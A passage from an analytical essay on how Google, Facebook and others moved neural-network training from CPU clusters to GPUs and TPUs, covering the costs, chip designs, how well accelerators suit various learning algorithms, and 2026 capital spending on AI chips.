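
Procurement delayed Google by perhaps a year, from Krizhevsky's arrival to its order for GPUs. The company's own rules and budgets are a better explanation for the delay than a chip shortage, since Krizhevsky could buy a GPU machine in a store.

Competition for researchers probably sped up the change, because a company that refused to buy GPUs would have had trouble attracting people who knew how to train large networks on them. Few people did, and Google, Facebook and Baidu all hired leading ones between 2013 and 2014. They were also hard to keep. Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015 to help found the research laboratory OpenAI, reportedly after Google offered him about twice as much money to stay.

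Google's CPU clusters may have delayed its move to GPUs by a year or so, mostly because its teams had built so much on DistBelief. But Google was not far behind companies that had less to replace, since Facebook announced a GPU server a month after Google released TensorFlow. The table shows the number of months since October 2012.

| Event | Type of use | Date | Months after AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
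| Google hires AlexNet's authors | Research | March 2013 | 5 |
| GPUs become the most common choice in surveyed papers | Research | 2013 | 3–14 |
| Facebook's researchers train AlexNet on four GPUs | Research | December 2013 | 14 |
| Google plans its order of 40,000 GPUs, by Metz's account | Research and products | Spring 2014 | about 18 |
| Krizhevsky trains on eight GPUs at Google | Research | April 2014 | 18 |
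| Google describes GoogLeNet, trained on CPUs | Research | September 2014 | 23 |
| Baidu describes its cluster of 144 GPUs | Research | January 2015 | 27 |
| Google describes FaceNet, trained on CPUs | Research | March 2015 | 29 |
| Google releases TensorFlow, with dozens of internal users already moved | Research and products | November 2015 | 37 |
| Dean says that Google also runs services on GPUs | Inference | November 2015 | 37 |
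| Google describes Inception-v3, trained on 50 GPUs | Research | December 2015 | 38 |
| Facebook announces its eight-GPU server | Research and products | December 2015 | 38 |
| Nvidia's data-center sales jump by 47% in one quarter | All | Spring 2016 | about 42 |

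## What became of the CPU investment

Google had bought its CPU servers mainly to run search, advertising and its other services. It kept using them for that work after it moved training elsewhere, so it lost very little of its investment in them. It lost more on software, because DistBelief and the code that Google's teams had written for it had no other use.

### How much had Google sunk?

Google had spare server capacity long before it trained large neural networks on its servers. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2018) write in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* that as early as 2006 the company considered putting GPUs or other specialized chips in its data centers. It decided against them because few programs could use such chips, and those few could run "virtually for free" on ordinary servers. A company needs enough servers for its busiest hour, which leaves many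 partly idle for the rest of the day.

DistBelief suited this spare capacity because it could tolerate losing machines. As late as 2016, according to Abadi and colleagues, Google's teams often trained networks on shared machines that another job could take over during training.

Google has not published what it spent on servers for training. Its capital spending, the money it puts into buildings, servers and other lasting equipment, at least gives a sense of scale. These figures come from its annual accounts:

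| Year | Capital spending | Depreciation and losses on disposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $3.27 billion | $1.99 billion |
| 2013 | $7.36 billion | $2.78 billion |
| 2014 | $10.96 billion | $3.52 billion |

The reported GPU order of $130 million equals 1.2% of Google's capital spending in 2014, and 0.6% of the three-year total. Google (2015) reported spending $3.55 billion in the last quarter of 2014, mostly on real estate, production equipment and data-center construction. At that rate, it spent as much as the GPU order every three to four days. The Register had predicted in April 2014 that deep learning would lead Google to buy more chips, but Google's accounts don't show how much of the increase in spending went to chips.

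The servers that trained neural networks were also a small part of Google's capital spending. The YouTube experiment used 1,000 machines, which the press estimated at $1 million, or 0.03% of Google's capital spending in 2012. If Google had run 20 jobs all year on 2,000 machines each, at $2,000 per machine, the equipment would have cost $80 million, or 2.4% of that year's spending, and all of it could have done other work afterward. Microsoft had even less at stake, since its whole Project Adam cluster had 120 servers.

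Google's depreciation and losses on disposal show no sign of a large write-off in 2013 or 2014. They should have jumped if Google had scrapped many servers early, but they rose by 40% in 2013 and 27% in 2014, much more slowly than capital spending. This is only weak evidence, because the figures also cover buildings and other equipment.

### What the software cost

Abadi and colleagues write that Google designed DistBelief for a large cluster of multicore servers and added GPU support later. DistBelief networks consisted of ready-made layers written in C++. Every machine had to follow the same routine for each batch, and that routine failed for some newer designs, such as recurrent networks, which contain loops.

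Teams that moved to TensorFlow had to rebuild their networks from smaller operations. Abadi and colleagues describe rebuilding Inception, the image network behind GoogLeNet, as a graph of 36,000 operations. Training involves chance, so two correct versions never give quite the same result, and a mistake may show up only after hours of computation. The engineers therefore started with a much smaller network. They also set the step size to zero, which turned learning off, and checked that the old and new systems calculated the same loss. They then matched the results on one machine before trying many. The new version trained six times as fast as the DistBelief version, though Abadi and colleagues don't say whether both ran on the same hardware.

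The move would have cost about $15 million if each of the 50-odd teams with DistBelief networks in their products needed two engineers for six months, at $300,000 per engineer per year. This is a guess, but the true figure would have to be far higher to matter much to Google, which spent $9.8 billion on research and development in 2014. The delay to other projects probably mattered more than the salaries.

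### When to replace a working machine

Written as a formula, and ignoring interest, the replacement rule tells a company to replace a working machine when

r ÷ q > (P ÷ L + R) ÷ Q

Here r is the old machine's yearly running cost and q is the work it does in a year. P is the new machine's price, L is the number of years it will last, and R and Q are its yearly running cost and work.

In a hypothetical example, an old CPU server was bought for $3,000, costs $300 a year to run and does one unit of training a year. A new GPU server costs $12,000, lasts three years, costs $2,000 a year to run and does 15 units a year.

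Old: $300 ÷ 1 = $300 per unit

New: ($12,000 ÷ 3 + $2,000) ÷ 15 = $400 per unit

The company should keep training on its old servers. Doing 15 units of work for another year would cost $4,500 on 15 old servers, or $6,000 if it buys the GPU server, so keeping the old ones is $1,500 cheaper. The $45,000 it paid for them doesn't affect the comparison, because that money is already spent in both cases.

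The answer changes if the company can use the old servers for other work. Suppose it also needs 15 more servers for search. A new server costs $3,000, lasts three years and costs $300 a year to run, for a total of $1,300 a year. An old server can do the same work.

| Situation | Choice | Old servers | GPU server | New search servers | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other use | Keep training on the old servers | $4,500 | – | – | $4,500 |
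| No other use | Train on a GPU server, switch off the old servers | – | $6,000 | – | $6,000 |
| Search needs 15 servers | Keep training on the old servers, buy new ones for search | $4,500 | – | $19,500 | $24,000 |
| Search needs 15 servers | Train on a GPU server, use the old servers for search | $4,500 | $6,000 | – | $10,500 |

When search needs more servers, buying the GPU server saves $13,500 a year. Training on an old server then effectively costs $1,300 per unit, because the company has to provide another server for search. In the formula, r has to include whatever the machine could earn or save elsewhere. The company stops training on CPUs but keeps all its CPU servers and uses them for search.

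Google was in much the same position. Its yearly capital spending more than tripled between 2012 and 2014, so it could easily reuse any server no longer needed for training.

The comparison should also include the cost of new software. If rewriting the code cost $15 million and each GPU server saved $13,500 a year, the savings from about 1,100 servers would cover the cost in a year. Google's reported order of 40,000 GPUs would fill 5,000 servers at eight cards each. A small company with ten GPU servers could never justify spending $15 million, but it would also have far less code to rewrite than 50 teams would.

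### The speech estimate and the first TPU

By mid-2012 DistBelief had produced a much more accurate speech-recognition network, and Google wanted to offer it to its users. Dean estimated that running it on CPUs would exceed the spare capacity and require doubling the number of computers in Google's data centers. He assumed that people would talk to Google more if it understood them better. In an interview with Gartenberg (2024) in *TPU transformation*, he described this scenario as hundreds of millions of people talking for three minutes a day.

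A rough check makes the estimate look plausible. If 300 million people each spoke to Google for three minutes a day, it would receive 54 billion seconds of speech daily, or 625,000 seconds every second. In 2011, Google's speech researchers needed 0.47 seconds of CPU time to process each second of live speech. At that rate, Google would need about 290,000 CPUs on average, and more at peak hours. A larger network would need even more.

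Google valued its property and equipment at $16.5 billion in its accounts at the end of 2013. That includes offices and land, but doubling the computers would still have cost far more than the GPU order. It would also have been slow, because Google would have had to build data centers and arrange for electricity as well as buy servers. Google couldn't wait for faster CPUs either, because Jouppi and colleagues estimate that CPU speed was by then growing by only about 3% a year.

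"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" describes a 2013 projection that Google's datacenters would need twice as much computing capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. In response, the paper reports, Google bought GPUs for training and began designing its own chip for inference, with the goal of doing ten times as much work for the money as GPUs. Google's CPU cluster had thus helped create the demand for accelerators by training a speech recognition network that would be too expensive to run on CPUs at that scale.

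The first TPU took 15 months to design, build and put into service. At its center is a grid of 256 × 256 = 65,536 small units, each of which multiplies and adds 8-bit integers. Vanhoucke and colleagues had used the same low-precision arithmetic in 2011 to speed up neural networks on CPUs. The chip runs at 700 million cycles per second, and each unit does two operations per cycle:

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

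Jouppi and colleagues compared it with the chips that Google could otherwise have used in 2015.

| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 GPU, one chip | First TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 2.6 trillion (8-bit) | 2.8 trillion (floating-point) | 92 trillion (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | 51 GB per second | 160 GB per second | 34 GB per second |
| Maximum power | 145 W | 150 W | 75 W |
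| Chips per server | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The TPU reads its memory more slowly than the CPU does, which limits its speed on many networks. One fully connected network does 200 multiplications and 200 additions for each byte of weights that the chip reads. The chip reads 34 GB per second, so it can do at most 13.6 trillion operations per second on this network, 15% of its peak. Fully connected networks made up 61% of Google's TPU use in July 2016, while convolutional networks, the kind that had made GPUs famous, made up only 5%.

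The TPU ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU and GPU it was tested against, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. Much of the speed came from its simplicity. The CPU and GPU lost much of their efficiency because users expect quick answers, which leaves no time to collect large batches of requests. Google's own engineers made these measurements and left out some newer Nvidia chips, because those chips did not check their internal memory for errors and Google would not use them in its data centers.

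Google expected to build fewer than 10,000 of the chips. According to Gartenberg, it built more than 100,000, for search, advertising, speech and other work, including AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at the board game Go.

These chips still needed CPUs. The TPU plugged into an existing server, whose CPU sent it instructions and ran the rest of the program. The neural networks took 100 to 1,500 lines of code, while the applications around them could have millions. For one image network, adding four TPUs to a server made it 80 times as fast and increased its power use by less than 20%.

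### Facebook's machines in 2018

Facebook designed its own GPU server in 2015 but still did most of its inference on CPUs more than two years later. In *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (2018), Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues describe which machines trained and ran Facebook's main services. The last column compares the computing capacity each service needed for inference, in rough multiples.

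| Service | Training | Inference | Inference capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed, which ranks posts | CPUs | CPUs | 100 |
| Facer, which recognizes faces | GPUs and CPUs | CPUs | 10 |
| Lumos, which analyzes images | GPUs | CPUs | 10 |
| Search | Varies | CPUs | 10 |
| Translation | GPUs | CPUs | 1 |
| Sigma, which detects spam and other anomalies | CPUs | CPUs | 1 |
| Speech recognition | GPUs | CPUs | 1 |

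News Feed accounts for about three-quarters of the inference capacity in the table. According to Hazelwood and colleagues, its initial training used both CPUs and GPUs, while the continuous updates afterward ran on CPUs. For face recognition, GPUs occasionally trained a general network, and then thousands of small CPU servers trained a simple model for each user, which took a few seconds.

Hazelwood and colleagues acknowledge that GPUs usually trained networks faster. But many of Facebook's CPU servers were idle when most of its users were asleep, so training on them during those hours cost little more than the electricity. CPUs also suited inference because most GPU designs favored processing a lot of data over answering a single request quickly.

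Facebook at first kept all the GPUs it used for its products in one data-center region, where its engineers could learn to maintain them. It later had to spread them out because the data were elsewhere and losing that region would have stopped all GPU training. It already had enough CPU servers in nearly every region to survive the loss of one.

### What Google lost and what it kept

Google's researchers began to move away from DistBelief's asynchronous training. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016) measured its main weakness, stale parameters, by training an 18-layer image network on 40 machines. The parameter servers made an average of 14.5 other updates between the time a machine fetched the top layer's parameters and the time they applied its gradient. For the bottom layer the average was 39, because each machine fetches that layer's parameters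 first and sends its gradient last. On a small digit-recognition network, gradients 20 updates old raised the error from 0.36% to 0.47%, and gradients 50 updates old raised it to 0.79%.

Synchronous training has no stale gradients, but every machine must wait for the slowest. With 100 GPU machines, the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of steps, while the last one did so in only 30%. The longest wait was over five minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore added backup machines, so that the parameter servers could, for example, use the first 96 gradients from 100 machines and ignore the last four. With 212 machines, training with backups finished 18 hours sooner than asynchronous training and produced a model about half a percentage point more accurate. With 53 machines, training with backups took three hours longer than asynchronous training.

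Microsoft had found asynchronous training slightly more accurate on its own digit-recognition test, so there was some reason to use it. But Abadi and colleagues point out that GPUs let researchers use hundreds of machines instead of thousands, so synchronous training meant waiting for fewer machines. Using backup machines was similar to the way DistBelief's Sandblaster duplicated work.

TensorFlow kept both of DistBelief's ways of dividing work, data parallelism and model parallelism. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) describes TensorFlow as combining ideas from DistBelief and Theano. Google's engineers also kept a number format first used to reduce network traffic. DistBelief shortened 32-bit numbers before sending them by dropping the last 16 bits, and the receiving machine filled the gap with zeros, so pi arrived as 3.140625. This halved the amount of data sent and hardly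 affected training, because neural networks tolerate small errors.

The number format now called bfloat16 was first used to save bandwidth in a CPU cluster, and later became the main format for training on Google's second- and third-generation TPUs. A circuit that multiplies two bfloat16 numbers needs 64 of the small adding circuits called full adders, compared with 576 for 32-bit numbers, so a chip has room for many more multipliers. In 2018 Intel announced that it would add the format to its CPUs.

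Many of the people stayed too. Dean and Corrado, who had described DistBelief in 2012, co-wrote the 2015 paper on TensorFlow. So did Vanhoucke, who had worked on speeding up speech recognition on CPUs, and Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet.

### Were the CPUs displaced?

GPUs replaced CPUs for training most image, speech and translation networks, but Google and Facebook kept their existing servers and added GPUs alongside them. CPU-only machines could also be part of a cluster that trained on GPUs. When Abadi and colleagues tested TensorFlow on rented GPU machines in 2016, they stored the network's parameters on seven CPU-only machines. They also mention document-analysis networks with several terabytes of parameters, too much for any one server's memory, so the objection that GPUs had too little memory still applied to these networks.

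The skeptical reading of 2012 is therefore largely right about hardware. But Google had to abandon much of its software, and that loss is closer to what a company would face if a new learning algorithm made its current code useless. Google gave up the software only after it had a replacement that its teams could move to one at a time.

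## Could today's accelerators run a different learning algorithm?

GPUs and TPUs are programmable, so they could run almost any new learning algorithm, but perhaps not at a useful speed. On the same chip, one algorithm may reach more than half of the peak speed and another less than 1%. A company that switched to an algorithm that ran this inefficiently could use only a small fraction of its chips' peak computing power.

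### What accelerators do fast

Accelerators are fastest at multiplying large matrices of low-precision numbers. Nvidia lists these peak speeds for its current Rubin GPU:

| Type of arithmetic | Peak, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| 4-bit matrix products, for training | 35,000 |
| 8-bit matrix products | 17,500 |
| 16-bit matrix products | 4,000 |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 130 |

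An algorithm that doesn't consist of matrix products runs at only the speed in the last row, about a thirtieth of the 16-bit matrix speed. That is still 80 times the peak speed of the GTX 580 cards that trained AlexNet.

Google's chips have a similar bias. The core of a training TPU is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbors, so the chip can use each number many times after reading it once. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) ranks this grid first among six design choices that other makers of training chips have also adopted. Another of the six is that software, not the chip, controls when data is moved in from memory. This works well when the data a program will need is known in advance, but an algorithm that can determine what it needs only as it runs would often have to wait.

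### Arithmetic intensity

A chip can't calculate faster than its data arrive. The arithmetic intensity of a calculation is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Every chip has a threshold, its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, and a calculation whose intensity is below the threshold leaves the chip waiting for data. The Rubin GPU can move 19.2 trillion bytes per second, so for 16-bit matrix products its threshold is

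4,000 trillion ÷ 19.2 trillion ≈ 208 operations per byte

The figures in Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* give 313 for Google's current training chip.

Multiplying two 6,000-by-6,000 matrices takes 2 × 6,000³ = 432 billion operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes a third, which at two bytes per number comes to 216 MB:

432 billion ÷ 216 million = 2,000 operations per byte

This is almost ten times the Rubin GPU's threshold. The arithmetic takes at least 108 microseconds and moving the data only 11, so memory doesn't slow the chip down.

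Now suppose that a layer of the same size has only 1% of the possible connections, at scattered positions, and handles one example at a time. Its 360,000 connections need one multiplication and one addition each. For every connection the chip reads a two-byte weight and a two-byte number that identifies the input:

720,000 ÷ 1.44 million = 0.5 operations per byte

At that intensity, the chip can do at most 9.6 trillion operations per second, 0.24% of its 16-bit peak. In practice it would be much slower, because starting any calculation on a GPU takes several microseconds and this one needs less than a tenth of a microsecond. If starting takes five microseconds, the newest GPU runs this layer at less than a tenth of the GTX 580's peak speed.

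Large batches help, as they did with AlexNet. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, shows that the intensity of a 16-bit matrix product roughly equals the batch size when the batch is small compared with the matrices. The Rubin GPU therefore needs batches of about 208 examples. A language model reaches that easily, since every token (a word or part of a word) counts as an example.

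The GTX 580 needed a batch of only about 16 examples to reach its peak speed. With one example at a time, it could reach 6% of that peak, while the Rubin GPU can reach 0.5% of its own. The Rubin GPU is still 200 times as fast as the GTX 580 on single examples, but its advantage on large batches is far greater.

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large language model trained at about 60% of the chips' peak speed. A new algorithm that reached only 0.5% of peak would have to need less than 1/120 as many operations to finish sooner on the same machines. The brain-like algorithm that Byrnes imagines, with a thousandth of the computing of a 2022 language model, would easily meet that requirement. A method that needed a tenth as many operations would still run slower, and so would look like a failure.

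### How Transformers fitted older chips

Of the major changes in deep learning, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has been the easiest to run on accelerators. Recurrent networks, which many earlier language systems used, must finish processing each word before starting the next. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, mostly through matrix products.

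Google's two reviews of its TPUs show how quickly the chips' workloads changed. The columns cover different mixtures of training and inference, so small differences between them mean little.

| Share of TPU use | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (both) | October 2022 (training) | 2026 (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks, including recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 24% | – |
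| Recurrent networks | 29% | 21% | 2% | under 0.5% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 12% | – |
| Transformers | – | 21% | 57% | 74% |

Google was well into designing its second TPU in May 2016, a year before its researchers introduced the Transformer. The block diagram of that chip also describes every training TPU since. Google has made the parts bigger and more numerous, which raised the peak 16-bit speed of a chip from 46 trillion to 2,307 trillion operations per second, but it has not had to change the basic plan. Jouppi and colleagues recall that skeptics expected such a specialized chip to go out of date quickly. They are describing their own product, but the shares in the table are strong evidence that the design did not.

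Even Transformers don't fit today's accelerators perfectly. In attention, the step in which a Transformer compares words, the chip calculates an exponential for every pair of words. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin, doubled the speed of matrix products, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), exponentials sped up less. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) gives figures for one block of attention, which compares 256 positions in a text with 128 others. The 16.8 million operations in the matrix products take 2,048 clock cycles, and so do the 32,768 exponentials, although there is only one exponential for every 500 or so of those operations.

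Programmers solved this without changing the chip. They had it run matrix multiplications and exponentials at the same time, and replaced some of the exponentials with approximations that need only multiplication and addition. In one profile of a tuned program, the matrix units were idle less than 4% of the time.

### Batch normalization and the second TPU

In early 2015, while Google was still designing its second TPU, two of its researchers published batch normalization, a method of rescaling a network's values. It shortened training so much that researchers no longer wanted to train image networks without it. The planned chip would have run it badly, and so could have been obsolete before Google built it.

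Batch normalization was a problem because it isn't a matrix product. The chip has to average each unit's values over the batch, measure their spread, and adjust every value separately. On a TPU, the vector unit does this work by applying one operation to a row of numbers. In the original plan, the row was 128 numbers long, while the matrix unit had 128 × 128 = 16,384 multipliers.

In a layer where each output depends on 256 inputs, the matrix unit produces 16,384 ÷ 256 = 64 outputs per cycle. If normalizing an output takes six operations, the vector unit normalizes 128 ÷ 6, or about 21, per cycle. The layer would then run at a third of the speed its matrix products allow.

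The engineers made the vector unit eight times as wide, so it could handle 1,024 numbers at once, or about 170 outputs per cycle in this example. They also added an instruction for one over the square root, which the rescaling needs. Google deployed the chip in 2017. If the paper had come out a year or two later, the design would already have been finished, and Google would probably have had to run its best image networks slowly until the next generation of the chip.

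Dean concludes that because chips take years to develop and must then stay useful for years, their designers have to predict what researchers will be doing two to five years ahead. He recommends that they plan with software engineers and machine-learning researchers. Google's designers had good advice, but they were also lucky, because the wider vector unit also suits the exponentials in Transformers, which did not exist in 2015.

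### How Coates and colleagues changed their network

In their 2013 GPU experiment at Stanford, Coates and colleagues used a chip that was already on sale, so they had to adapt the network to the chip. They started with a network like Google's, in which each unit took input only from its own small patch of the image. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels in three colors has 1,200 values, and the whole image has 120,000, so 99% of the possible connections were missing.

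Software for ordinary matrix products would have wasted nearly all its work on zeros, and general software for sparse matrices was slow, so the group wrote its own code. That code reached only 300 billion operations per second on a GTX 680, which could do 1,080 billion on ordinary matrices.

The researchers then grouped the units into blocks in which every unit looked at the same patch. For each block, the GPU could collect the weights that weren't zero and the pixels they applied to, and multiply two small, dense matrices. With blocks of 96 units and batches of 96 images, the gain in arithmetic intensity is large. At four bytes per number:

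one unit with its own patch: 230,400 operations ÷ 466,000 bytes ≈ 0.5

a block of 96 units: 22.1 million operations ÷ 958,000 bytes ≈ 23

(The original code did better than the first figure suggests, because neighboring patches overlap, so the GPU could reuse some pixels.) The three main training calculations now ran at 702, 808 and 885 billion operations per second, 65% to 82% of the speed for ordinary matrices.

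This left the researchers less freedom in designing the network. To keep the total number of units the same, they had to space the patches farther apart. They made this change to suit the hardware rather than to improve learning. It probably did little harm, since the smaller of their two networks still recognized faces better than Google's.

### Sparse and brain-inspired algorithms

Ideas for learning algorithms that differ more from today's usually come from the brain. Only a small share of its neurons are active at any moment, each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, and connections seem to adjust locally. Some of these properties would suit a GPU much better than others.

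GPUs can run at least some local learning rules efficiently. In the simplest one, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a weight grows in proportion to its input times its unit's output. If a layer has inputs X and outputs Y, the total change for a batch is XᵀY. This has the same form as XᵀG, the weight gradient in backpropagation, so a GPU can calculate it equally fast. Hebb's rule also needs one fewer matrix product, because no gradient has to go to the layer below.

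Sparsity, which means leaving out connections, is harder to exploit. A Rubin GPU does ordinary arithmetic about 31 times more slowly than 16-bit matrix products, so leaving out connections saves no time until about 97% of them are gone. With 99% gone, the computation runs at most about three times as fast. GPUs have a faster mode for matrices with many zeros, but it works only if the zeros follow a set pattern.

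Chipmakers have nonetheless built hardware for irregular work when they had a product that needed it. Google's recommendation models look up scattered rows in enormous tables, which matrix units do badly, so every training TPU includes small processors called SparseCores. On the fourth generation, they made these models five to seven times faster and took up about 5% of the chip, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Google could be sure of using the hardware because advertising and search ranking depend on recommendation models, whereas a new learning algorithm would at first have no products that depend on it.

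Spiking networks take sparsity further than ordinary sparse networks, because their units send nothing between brief signals called spikes. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's experimental Loihi 2, suit these networks because they store each weight next to the circuit that uses it and do most of their work only when a spike arrives.

A GPU can still be faster than Loihi 2. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compares the two chips on a brain-inspired method that describes an image with as few features as possible by having units compete and suppress one another. Loihi 2 used substantially less energy in every test, not counting the power a chip draws when idle. The GPU finished much sooner when the filters were one pixel apart, but its lead shrank when they were two pixels apart. The method slides the same filters across the whole image, and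 GPUs are good at such regular work, so a brain-inspired algorithm isn't necessarily slow on a GPU.

### Learning from one example at a time

Continual learning is a clearer mismatch for today's accelerators. A robot that encounters a new object should learn from it immediately, without forgetting the old ones. If each example changes the weights before the next one arrives, the batch size is one, so the accelerator can't process several examples in parallel.

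Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, measured this case on videos of 40 kinds of objects. Their algorithm, CLP, stores typical examples called prototypes and labels each new video frame by the most similar one. If none is close enough, it adds another. In the spiking version for Loihi 2, the closest prototype fires first and silences the rest, so the chip doesn't have to compare all the scores in one place.

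For comparison, the team used an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots with a GPU and a six-core CPU. The team also tested three other methods on it: nearest class mean (NCM), which keeps one average prototype for each kind of object; Replay, which keeps old examples and trains on them again; and SLDA, which keeps statistics on how the inputs vary together.

| Method | Machine | Accuracy | Time per example, milliseconds | Energy per example, millijoules |
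|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP, spiking version | Loihi 2 | 90.0% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| CLP | CPU | 93.0% | 0.54 | 3.52 |
| CLP | GPU | 93.0% | 1.39 | 9.15 |
| NCM | CPU | 84.5% | 0.73 | 4.84 |
| NCM | GPU | 84.5% | 1.60 | 11.02 |
| Replay | GPU | 90.8% | 2.41 | 17.04 |
| Replay | CPU | 90.8% | 5.35 | 47.47 |
| SLDA | GPU | 96.2% | 2.15 | 20.17 |
| SLDA | CPU | 96.2% | 5.74 | 55.04 |

Running the same basic algorithm, Loihi 2 was 4.2 times as fast as the GPU and used 1/183 as much energy. The CPU also outperformed the GPU on CLP and NCM, but the GPU did better on Replay and SLDA, which need more arithmetic.

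The GPU was slow because it spent its time starting calculations rather than doing them. The heaviest method in the study needed about 100 times as much arithmetic as the lightest, but took at most 1.7 times as long on the GPU. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers made no method faster. Replay needs about 10 million operations per example, and the GPU performed only about 4 billion per second when running it, less than a three-hundredth of a GTX 580's peak. For CLP, Loihi 2 performed six times as many operations per example as the GPU but was still faster.

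Several of the researchers work at Intel, which makes Loihi 2. The test was also small. Loihi 2 had room for 300 prototypes of 1,280 numbers each, which is 384,000 weights, or less than 1% of AlexNet's. The method used to silence the other prototypes would need too many connections if there were thousands of prototypes. An ordinary pretrained network had also converted each frame into those 1,280 numbers beforehand, a step that takes 4.8 milliseconds on the Jetson's GPU. Including that step, moving CLP from the GPU to Loihi 2 would cut the total from 6.2 to 5.1 milliseconds, a much smaller speedup than for CLP alone.

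*CLANE* (2026) extends the comparison to the network that prepares the data. Its system learns to recognize human actions from an event camera, a sensor that reports only changes in brightness. The learning step used 95 times less energy on Loihi 2 than on a Jetson Orin Nano and ran ten times as fast, with a 2.6% loss in accuracy. A spiking network that prepared the data on Loihi 2 was also about 30 times as fast as a conventional one on the Jetson, but the two networks had different designs, so the speedup isn't due to the chip alone.

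Even the neuromorphic chip did not fully suit its algorithm. Hajizada and colleagues expected updating only the winning prototype to save time, but it took as long as updating all of them because Loihi 2 reads every adjustable weight whenever it learns. Running the learning step once per example, instead of at each of 20 time steps, did make the whole process 5.6 times as fast.

A data center, unlike a robot, can run thousands of learners side by side. That would spread out the overhead of starting each calculation, but if every learner had its own weights, the chip would still have to read a separate matrix for each example, so the memory problem would remain. How To Scale Your Model includes this case as an exercise. With 8-bit numbers, the intensity is about 2 however many learners there are, while the Rubin GPU's threshold for 8-bit products is about 900. If the learners shared one set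 of weights and updated it together, the chip would run at full speed, but this would be ordinary batch training. Continual learning would therefore fit today's fleets worse the more each copy of a model had to learn separately.

### Have researchers only tried what runs well?

Jouppi and colleagues can cite a decade in which researchers replaced most of their network designs and the same kind of chip ran all of them. When a design didn't suit the chip, engineers rewrote a program or widened a vector unit. It seems reasonable to expect that similar adjustments will handle the next change.

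But this record would look much the same if researchers had dropped every idea that ran badly. The Transformer's designers at Google listed easy parallel computation among its main advantages, so its good fit with accelerators was no accident. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues that popular machine learning algorithms in general consist mainly of matrix products because GPUs are so efficient at them. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a design that trains efficiently attracts better tools and more investment, until its dominance looks like proof that it is the right one. Hooker, who uses the term "hardware lottery" for an idea winning because it suits the available hardware, asks how far researchers will "overfit" to the machines they have.

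Software adds to the problem. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, argue that accelerators encourage engineers to write large, inflexible routines for a few standard operations and keep optimizing them. A researcher who needs a different operation has to write a new routine or accept a slow one. The Stanford group had this problem in 2013, even though one of its members worked for Nvidia.

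The pressure is real, but I would not conclude from it that a better algorithm exists and only lacks the right chip. In the Loihi 2 experiment, the brain-inspired method used much less energy, which matters in a robot, but the most accurate method was SLDA, a conventional statistical technique running on the GPU.

A good algorithm is also less likely now to go entirely unnoticed because it doesn't suit the hardware. In ordinary arithmetic, one Rubin GPU is faster than 80 of the cards that made neural networks respectable. Researchers can find enough processors for an algorithm that suits CPUs too, since five of Nvidia's current 72-GPU racks contain nearly as many CPU cores as the cluster in Google's cat experiment. They can also count the operations or examples a method needs, as well as the hours it takes. A method that needed a hundredth of the usual computation would stand out in a small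 experiment even if it ran no faster than the standard one. It would be much harder to find out whether the method kept its advantage at full size, because a large test on the wrong chips could cost as much as training a leading model.

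## How today's fleets differ from the CPU clusters of 2012

Google's reported order for 40,000 GPUs in 2014 needed its chief executive's approval. In the 12 months to spring 2026, Amazon received more than 2.1 million AI chips, or about 40,000 every week. More than half were its own Trainium accelerators. A company that had to abandon a fleet of that size would lose far more than Google did when it stopped training on CPUs.

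### Spending, and how much of it buys accelerators

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts their 2025 spending at roughly $380 billion, but Zeoli seems to count more narrowly, since his figure for 2026 is $670 billion.

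Google alone expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026, roughly 60 times as much as in 2012. At its third-quarter rate, it spends the price of the 2014 GPU order in less than six hours.

None of these companies publishes what it spends on accelerators. The nearest figure comes from Alphabet, Google's parent company, which put about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, and the rest into data centers. If that share holds for the whole year, the sum is

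$200 billion × 65% = $130 billion

That is a thousand times the reported GPU order. It is an upper limit on accelerator spending, because it includes ordinary servers and network switches. Even if accelerators make up only half of it, they would account for about a third of Google's capital spending, compared with 1.2% for the 2014 order.

If the other three companies divide their spending in the same proportions as Alphabet, the four will buy about $475 billion worth of servers and networking equipment in 2026. This estimate is probably too high, since Amazon's spending also covers warehouses.

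### Other uses for the machines

The servers that ran DistBelief could go back to running search. Similarly, a company that stops training on an accelerator can use it for inference or rent it out. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep older GPUs useful. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task at roughly a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model.

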